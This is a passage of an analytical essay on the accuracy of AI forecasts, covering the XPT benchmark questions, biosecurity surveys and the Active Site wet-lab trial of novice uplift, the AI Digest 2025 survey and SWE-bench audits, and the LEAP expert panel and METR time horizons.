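| Correlation between questions | Effective number of questions | Odds in the experts' favor |
| --- | --- | --- |
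| 0 | 4 | 65 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 14 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5 to 1 |

Nobody has measured the correlation, but 0.5 seems a reasonable guess for questions this similar, and it could well be higher.

Even the starting ratio of 65 to one is probably too high. The benchmark ratios compare the chances each group gave to a score at least as high as the real one, but a strict likelihood ratio would compare the probability each group put close to that score. If both groups' forecasts were bell curves of equal width, the ratios for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY would fall to about 1.8, 2.3 and 1.4. Multiplying these by the Olympiad's 3.7 would give about 21 to one, and a correlation of 0.5 would reduce that to roughly three to one.

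These figures may come from very few AI experts. According to Hadshar, five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom and nine answered the one about advanced AI, while around 30 superforecasters answered each. If similar numbers answered the benchmark questions, one or two people could have changed the experts' probabilities a lot. The Hypermind participant who knew GPT-4's score early also took part in the XPT, and apparently didn't answer its MMLU question either.

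The experts' advantage may come only partly from knowing more about AI. Many of them had ties to effective altruism, and people in that movement may have expected fast AI progress regardless of their technical knowledge. A different sample of AI researchers might have given lower probabilities.

Ranking the two groups with confidence would require many more questions, on less closely related parts of AI. For comparison, the contest for forecasting bots in Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* had over 300 yes/no questions. On the XPT results alone, someone who initially trusted both groups equally should now favor the experts on language-model progress by perhaps three or five to one. Someone who initially favored the superforecasters by three to one, because of their record in geopolitics, should now be roughly undecided.

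## Forecasts about AI in biology: a test passed early and a trial that found no benefit

The XPT's experts forecast AI progress more accurately than its superforecasters because they expected more of it. Two later surveys about AI in biology show that higher expectations don't always make forecasts more accurate. In the first, forecasters predicted when AI would match a top team of virologists on a written test, and most gave dates at least five years too late. In the second, forecasters predicted how much AI would help beginners with real laboratory work. Most expected a large benefit, but researchers then did not find one. The worry behind both surveys is that AI could help someone without scientific training make a dangerous virus.

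### The virology test

SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong and how to fix them. Three dozen leading experts took portions of the test and averaged 22%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. Among other things, they asked when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most participants said after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. But the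 researchers checked with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched a group of top virologists by April 2025.

Part of the error may have come from misjudging virologists rather than AI. The researchers seem to have measured the human teams only after the survey, so forecasters had to guess how well the best team would do. A forecaster who expected the top team to score 80% would have predicted too late a date even if they were right about how fast AI was improving. The Hindustan Times reports that the latest models score 55% to 61%, about the level of the best human teams.

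This can't explain everything, because the forecasters' dates for other capabilities were also too late. The survey covered thirteen AI capabilities, and most experts expected them to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has probably already reached a second one, the ability to give strong answers to long-form questions about biological threats.

### What experts thought a pass would mean

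Williams and colleagues also asked for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test by early 2026. The generalists gave similar answers. If the annual risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade would be about 3% at the lower figure and 14% at the higher one.

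The two estimates are consistent only if the experts thought an early pass was unlikely. An overall risk of 0.3% and a risk of 1.5% after a pass imply at most a one-in-five chance of a pass, and a lower chance if there is any risk without one. (This limit may not hold exactly for medians, since the median forecaster can be a different person on each question.) So when o3 turned out to have passed already, anyone who took the forecasts at face value should have raised their estimate to about 1.5%.

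There is little sign that forecasters raised their estimates. In the second survey, conducted after o3's result, respondents again put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, even though they were also counting outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys recruited different mixes of people, and some respondents may not have known about o3. AI companies had also strengthened their safeguards during 2025, which could have kept the estimate down. Still, the comparison suggests that a conditional forecast may not show what people will believe once the condition is met.

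The experts also seem to have considered a high test score about as worrying as the practical ability it is meant to predict. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.5% if AI passed a written test and 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. This looks odd, because the second development sounds much more dangerous. With 46 experts, the gap between the medians may be noise, and an AI that matched top virologists could also help people who already have training.

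They were more optimistic about safeguards. In the influenza scenario, the median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required synthetic DNA makers to screen customers and orders. A policymaker who supported both measures because of this result would be relying on forecast-based feedback.

About 57 years would have to pass without an epidemic before the evidence favored the lower risk estimate by even two to one. A laboratory trial can show within months whether AI gives beginners one of the skills that the estimates depend on, although it can't measure the risk of an epidemic.

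### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran such a trial between June and August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters switched off.

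All participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They were told what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks together stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a low-risk virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

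Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 people without it (6.6%).

### What the forecasters expected

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists made before the results came in. The table gives median forecasts of the share of participants who would complete the core tasks. The last column is the difference between the two medians.

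| | Internet only | With AI | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The median forecast for the group without AI may have been accurate. If the true success rate had been the predicted 12%, a group of 76 would still have had five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. Chance is very unlikely to explain the error in the forecast for the group with AI. At the predicted rate of 27%, four or fewer of 77 people would succeed about once in a million tries. Even at the superforecasters' prediction of 16%, this would happen only about once in 280.

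The trial's designers had expected an even larger benefit from AI. They chose the trial's size on the assumption that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, so the median forecaster was closer to the actual result.

The virologists did worst, mostly because they overestimated how well beginners would do without AI. They expected 30% to succeed with only the internet, more than four times the actual figure. Perhaps people who do this work every day forget how hard it was to learn. They were not unusually optimistic about what AI would add. Their forecasts imply that it would multiply a beginner's chances by about 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters and 2.25 for the whole sample.

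The superforecasters came closest on both numbers because their forecasts were lower. This reversed the ranking from the XPT's AI questions, where lower forecasts had made them less accurate.

But the gaps between the groups are noisy. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and found that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one they saw about 7% of the time for the group with AI and 18% for the group without. For superforecasters against all the experts, the figures were 24% and 73%. These tests compare averages, so a few extreme answers can hide a clear gap between medians. The researchers also resampled their data many times at random. In just over 75% of the draws, the superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. They call this order robust, which seems too strong when it may have failed to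 hold in nearly a quarter of the draws. These results also come from a single trial, and a different experiment might have favored a different group.

### How much the trial rules out

A trial with nine successes can't measure AI's effect precisely. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result. Participants with AI succeeded 0.79 times as often as those without it, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. So AI could have cut a beginner's chances by about three-quarters or more than doubled them.

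The forecasters' ratio of 2.25 is inside that interval, so although the trial refutes the forecast that about a quarter of beginners with AI would succeed, it does not refute the idea that AI could double their chances. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people succeeding without AI, a trial this size would detect a doubling of the odds only 36% of the time and a tripling 73% of the time.

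Hong and colleagues also ran a secondary analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with about an 86% chance that the effect is positive. The 95% interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main analysis, which they had specified in advance.

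Results on the individual tasks suggest a modest benefit. In the group with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group did better on 21 of them, all but the last step of assembling DNA. The steps depend on each other, so these are not 21 independent results. Still, the trial's failure to detect a benefit for the whole job does not show that AI was useless.

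These findings apply to mid-2025 models, used by people who had received four hours of AI training. Luca Righetti, who worked on both the trial and the virology test survey, notes in a 2026 post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that four new frontier models came out during the trial.

### Why a high test score didn't become practical help

AI does help similar beginners with written biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of these tasks and found that those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The researchers had scores for experts using the internet on four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis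 than with physical laboratory work.

The factor of four and the trial's 1.4 are not directly comparable, because answering a question correctly is much easier than completing weeks of laboratory work. Comparing the AI with the person using it is more useful. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%. Part of the gap may arise because the novices used older models. But Zhang and colleagues also found that models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so novices fail to draw on a good part of the models' knowledge even before any laboratory work begins.

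For AI to help a beginner in the laboratory, the model has to be able to give the right answer, and the beginner has to get that answer from it, recognise it as right, and then carry out the work by hand. The virology test measures only the first of these steps, but success in the trial required all of them, so forecasters could underestimate AI's performance on the test and overestimate its benefit in the laboratory. Someone who responded to the test result by raising every forecast about AI would have made a worse forecast for the trial.

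There is evidence of problems at each stage. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if the hard part is seeing how a skilled person does something. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work, even though the models could have examined it. But people who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells, so asking too few questions can't be the whole explanation.

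The models would also often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tried to work out how much these errors mattered. They went through the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task, where participants had to choose the right materials before doing anything by hand.

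Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got as far as requesting materials, and 12 succeeded. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of materials in their last attempt, and another four used a method that couldn't work. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, of whom 12 (41%) did. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, which made a lack of hands-on skill appear to be the obstacle, but many had requested several materials, only some of which were right.

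If so, bad advice stopped more people than it had seemed to, and poor manual skill stopped fewer. The 41% probably overestimates how well everyone would do with good advice, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. But with newer models, the advice could improve much faster than beginners can gain manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly written questions.

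Righetti suggests that trials like this one may underestimate what AI can do in the real world, because participants may need longer to learn to use it well and other developers may take months to build tools that make it more useful. He still thinks the result suggests that the current risk is lower than most experts had inferred from test scores.

### How the result changed risk estimates

Parry and colleagues surveyed their 77 forecasters again three months after the first survey, and 65 replied. The respondents had by then seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. When they were asked again about a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

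The downward shift is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 35 people who changed their estimates had moved up or down at random, the probability of at least 26 moving down would be about 3 in 1,000. The size of the shift is less certain because the starting median depends on which respondents are included. One chart shows it as 0.2% instead of 0.3%, which a footnote attributes to a different set of respondents.

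The forecasters' own conditional estimates might have justified a bigger cut. When asked to suppose that a 2026 repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, they put the outbreak risk at 0.7%, a bit more than double the 0.3% baseline. They had expected about 27% success in the 2025 trial, which found 5%, yet they cut their estimate by only a third. That is reasonably defensible, because a failure with mid-2025 models is weak evidence about the models people will have in 2028.

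These answers are harder to reconcile with the first survey, in which the median expert's estimate of the risk rose fivefold in response to a written test score. In this survey, the median respondent roughly doubled the estimate for a fivefold difference in what beginners could do in a laboratory. The samples and the definitions of an outbreak differ, but one would expect the practical result to matter more.

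The estimates also moved closer together. In the first survey, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, and in the second the range was much narrower. This is a bigger change than months of argument produced in the XPT, possibly because a measured result settles disagreements better than debate does. But people who see the group's forecasts often move towards them, so the range might have narrowed even if nobody had learned anything from the trial. We can't tell from the survey how much each effect contributed.

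More accurate forecasters didn't hold very different views about outbreaks. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 respondents (ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts) who had done best across twelve questions about the trial. This group's median estimate was 0.18% before the results and 0.10% afterwards, a little below everyone else's. The middle half of the group's estimates before the results ran from 0.01% to about 0.7%, so the small gap between the two groups' medians doesn't mean much.

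### What a repeat might find

More than a year after the trial, nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models. Righetti would like trials about twice a year, but the first one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Written tests are faster, and SecureBio has kept using them. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found OpenAI's newest flagship highly capable on SecureBio's biology benchmarks, but not distinctly better than earlier models. Such benchmarks don't measure whether beginners now get more done in a laboratory.

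If someone repeats the trial, the results can be checked against existing forecasts. After seeing the 2025 results, the respondents expected 7% of people with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. That range looks far too narrow, because one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

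The forecasters may also have overcorrected. If newer models gave good advice to all 60 people who started the DNA task and 41% of them succeeded, about 25 would complete it instead of 12. If the number who finished all three core tasks also doubled, it would reach eight out of 77, or about 10%, close to what the forecasters expect for 2030. This rough estimate is probably too high, because only 18% of the AI group produced the virus, and better advice on DNA wouldn't necessarily help with that.

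## The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations about AI, asked people to predict how far AI would advance by the end of 2025. Most respondents already expected rapid progress. Their median forecasts for benchmark scores were much closer to the actual results than the forecasts in the Hypermind contest or the XPT had been, but they expected about half the revenue that AI companies actually earned.

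AI Digest ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents after filtering. They recruited through social media, a mailing list and their own networks, so the respondents largely selected themselves. Lifland, who came 70th in Hypermind's 2022 round, was in charge of resolving the questions and kept his name off the leaderboard.

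Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with the organisers. About 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The term means AI that does every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity. These views are common among people who work on AI safety but not among superforecasters.

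### Forecasts and results

Five questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong human solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source Python software. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. OSWorld tests simple computer chores, such as adding page numbers to a document, and FrontierMath has several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems. The other two questions in the table are about money and public opinion.

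| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

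Four of the five benchmark results were above the median forecast, two of them only slightly. If the questions were unrelated, a calibrated crowd would see four or more results above its medians about 19% of the time, so this is little evidence of bias.

The respondents also seem to have judged their own uncertainty reasonably well. Between a third and two-fifths of those answering each question added an 80% interval. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of these intervals contained the result, ranging from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. But people who entered an interval may be more careful than the rest, and the hundreds of intervals cover only five outcomes.

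The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect partly by accident. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, after about a third of the people on the leaderboard had answered. Their median forecast was below the 24% that OpenAI reported for o3, so it was already too low with a year to go. People who answered afterwards overcorrected, and their median was somewhat too high. The two errors roughly cancelled in the combined median. If AI Digest had closed the survey in mid-December, the FrontierMath forecast would have looked like another severe underestimate.

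Two of the other results are less reliable than they appear in the table. The RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and leading models that weren't tested might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting score and the result come from somewhat different versions of the test. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result stood at 66.3%, but a later correction to 72.6% doubled the error to 12.6 points.

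### Why the Cybench forecast was too low

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts in writing, and Epoch AI guesses from these explanations that the Cybench error had two main causes. Some respondents thought the tasks were hard and did not extrapolate from the existing trend. Many also expected AI companies to withhold high scores, because a model that does well on Cybench could presumably help with cyberattacks, and publishing the score would invite scrutiny.

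Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third in the survey, notes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the winning score came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks Anthropic had set up. People who forecast a published record have to predict what companies will disclose as well as what their models can do, and some forecasters in this survey seem to have underestimated how much companies would disclose.

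The survey also gave respondents an outdated starting point. It listed the best Cybench score as 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later found out that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecaster expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to 45% gives a forecast of 72%, which would have halved the error.

### What the audit of SWE-bench Verified changes

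SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Respondents argued that coding problems suit models trained to reason step by step, and that companies work hard to raise this score because they advertise it. Some added that scores tend to climb quickly through the middle of a benchmark's range, so a system already at 72% should soon approach the maximum.

Epoch AI thought these arguments were sound and was puzzled that the result wasn't closer to 90%. It doubted that faulty problems were holding scores down, since earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%.

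A few weeks into 2026, OpenAI published an audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, that suggests a higher rate. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests require a particular function name that the problem doesn't mention, and others check for features it doesn't ask for.

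About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed, which leaves 418, or 84%, that a system could fairly be expected to solve. To reach the median forecast of 88%, or 440 problems, a system would have had to solve every sound problem and about 22 of the flawed ones.

Models still solve some flawed problems because the answers were in their training data. The problems come from public code, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled the software's release notes, which named a setting that the hidden tests required.

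Faulty tests lowered the record score, while memorised answers raised it. If about 31 of the problems solved by the system that scored 80.9% were flawed, it solved roughly 374 of the 418 sound ones, or 89%. Forecasters predicted almost exactly that score for the whole test. This is only a rough guess, and memorised answers may have helped with the sound problems too. But it makes the overshoot very weak evidence that forecasters expected too much of AI coding.

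The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make its rivals' models look better than they are. But OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified, so it was also criticising its own work.

AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on the benchmark by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calls this progress surprisingly slow. The best score was also well short of 84%, so the flawed problems found in the audit can explain only part of the gap.

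Switching to a newer benchmark didn't solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdrew the recommendation. The best score is higher than the roughly 70% of tasks that are sound, so models must be passing some broken ones. Some tests are too weak to catch an incomplete fix. Anyone who scores forecasts on such a benchmark needs to know about these faults before deciding whether the forecasters misjudged AI.

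### Revenue and public concern

The survey asked about annualized revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI alone reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, more than the median forecast for all three companies combined. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the actual total, the lowest share for any question.

Some respondents may have thought the question meant total revenue for the year, which is lower than annualized revenue when a company is growing. But of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, only two clearly made this mistake, while nine clearly referred to annualized revenue. Cotra misread the question, but she thinks it made no difference because she multiplied the survey's starting figure by the growth she expected.

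The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it included OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4. Applying that factor to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which would have closed around 40% of the gap between the forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the error arose because the respondents, who expected more from AI than nearly anyone else, still underestimated growth, which was almost fivefold.

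By contrast, respondents overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. The polling company Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem. The median forecast was that the share naming technology would more than quadruple, to 2%, but it rose only slightly. A few people forecast more than 5% because they expected job losses and safety fears to alarm the public. People who think about AI every day may easily overestimate how much others think about it.

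### OpenAI's risk levels

OpenAI rates how risky its models are before it adds safeguards, and respondents also predicted whether these ratings would rise. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would. Both did, and the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rose from medium to high, which the median respondent had given only a 30% chance. A fourth question, about persuasion, had a median of 40% but never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

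The average Brier score for the three resolved questions is 0.26, against 0.25 for someone who answered 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but this result is clearly less impressive than the benchmark forecasts.

Respondents who doubted the weapons rating would rise argued that AI couldn't invent truly new threats and wouldn't give beginners meaningful help. Epoch AI thinks they were right about new threats but wrong about beginners, since GPT-5.2 seems to have met OpenAI's standard for helping people with basic training. But the question depended on OpenAI's rating of its own model. Active Site's trial found no clear benefit for beginners who used mid-2025 models in a real laboratory, so those respondents may have been wrong mainly about how OpenAI would classify its models.

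OpenAI replaced its rating system in April, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the weapons question unresolved. They eventually counted it as a yes.

### Early and late timelines

People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. Neither group was clearly more accurate. Individual accuracy scores ran from about −6 to 2, where higher is better. The early group averaged −0.014 and the late group 0.059. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 39% of the time.

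AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the median respondent expected human-level AI in 2030 and that the median benchmark forecasts were about right. It says that, taken naively, this would mean the world is roughly on track for human-level AI in 2030. But respondents who expected it later did just as well, so the same argument would support their dates too.

The two groups may also disagree about whether benchmark scores measure what matters, which the scores themselves can't settle. A person who doesn't believe they do can expect scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued for timelines of several decades.

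### Learning or a different crowd?

The good medians might show that forecasters had learned from their earlier misses, and there are some signs of this. Respondents raised their forecasts after o3. Cotra believes she used to underestimate benchmark progress, but this time she overestimated it on nearly every benchmark in the survey. She had not recorded clear predictions in earlier years, so nobody can check whether she did underestimate it then.

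The simpler explanation is that AI Digest surveyed different people. People who expect rapid progress will look accurate whenever progress is rapid, even if they haven't learned anything. Experts on another panel, surveyed late in 2025, still gave forecasts that were far too low. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that their median forecast for the best 2026 score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark, was 14%. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

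Respondents with early timelines did not beat those with late ones, so high expectations were not all that mattered. But even the late group expected faster progress than most people do, so this comparison can't show how a typical superforecaster would have done. The difference in who took part probably explains most of the improvement over earlier contests.

### The 2026 edition

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. They don't appear to have published any interim results. The nearest substitute is Cotra's scoring of the forecasts she made that January for 2026.

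She predicted that by December 2026 the best AI system would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The record was then about five hours. In February, METR, where she now works, estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was weak evidence by itself, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but she no longer thought that AI would still struggle with 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours.

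By August she had also reviewed ten predictions about practical tasks. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) concludes that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. AI was furthest ahead in mathematics but still far from being able to organise a wedding.

Cotra's numerical forecasts for 2026 also look low. She expected a FrontierMath score of perhaps 80% by the end of the year, and combined annualized revenue of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the FrontierMath record reached 94% by September and that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at $100 billion by July. Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 had mostly been too high, but lowering her 2026 forecasts to correct for that would have made them even less accurate.

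## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025–2026

AI Digest's respondents chose themselves, so their good forecasts don't show that forecasters in general had improved. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched in June 2025, recruits people for their standing and asks the same group new questions about once a month for three years. By July 2026 it had completed ten rounds, or waves. FRI doesn't appear to have published a full scoring yet, but actual outcomes have already reached or nearly reached the levels given in several of the forecasts.

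### Who is on the panel

FRI recruited 339 experts, according to the project's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). They are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers FRI weights to match the US population. Only 20 of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so few panelists are likely to know much about unreleased models.

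Not every panelist answers every wave. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. About two-thirds of the experts and superforecasters completed both the first wave and the eighth. The panel still has far more people than the XPT, whose AI results may depend on fewer than ten AI experts.

The four groups of experts make similar forecasts. FRI compared the groups in pairs on questions from the first three waves and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists, for example, were not noticeably more sceptical than computer scientists. The panel's median would probably be much the same with a different mix of fields, but combining fields can't correct a mistake they all share.

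### A coding score expected in 2030

The panel's clearest early miss is its forecast for the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark. The median expert expected 14% for 2026, but GPT-5.2 scored 33%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, the median expert didn't expect 33% until the end of 2030, almost five years after AI reached it.

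The experts' error looks smaller when counted in problems solved. A reader commenting on FRI's post noted that the hard section had 15 problems and that each of the four then-leading models had solved one. In those terms, the median expert expected the best model to solve about two in 2026 and five in 2030, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The reader added that the four earlier models had solved three different problems between them, which makes five a smaller increase. This is a fair point about AI capabilities in general, but the panel was forecasting the best score by a single system.

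Luck may also have contributed. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve at least five of 15 about 5% of the time. If four equally good models each made one independent attempt, at least one would reach that score about 18% of the time. The problem set also changes over time, which gives models more chances at a set they do well on. The record could have reached 33% even if the experts were roughly right about what AI could do. But they were asked to forecast a record, so they should have allowed for lucky runs.

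A forecast from the panel's first months looks worse. In 2025, only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to saturate the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030. By September 2026, the record score on the benchmark was 94%, according to Todd.

However, the first errors to appear on questions like these were bound to be underestimates, because a new record can show at any time that a forecast for the end of 2026 was too low, but a forecast can't be shown to be too high until the year is over. A fair count of the panel's errors has to wait until all the questions with the same deadline have resolved.

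### METR's time horizon

FRI also asked about the "time horizon", which METR uses to track AI progress. It measures how long a task an AI system can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI system attempt each task six times and fits a curve relating the system's success rate to task length. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts an 80% success rate. AI is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes, so a system with a three-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for three hours.

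The curve has a simple form:

odds of success = (H / t)^β

In this formula, t is the time a human needs, H is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At the 80% horizon, the odds of success are four to one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, on an older version of METR's tasks. These figures imply a β of about 0.58, so doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by a third. The model would have about a 71% chance of completing a task that takes a person an hour.

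The table shows the panel's median forecasts for the 80% horizon, taken from a survey that ran between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It also includes an earlier forecast about ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI systems' forecasting ability.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
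| Year AI beats the superforecaster mark on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The record 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That was above the public's median forecast and 10% away from the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

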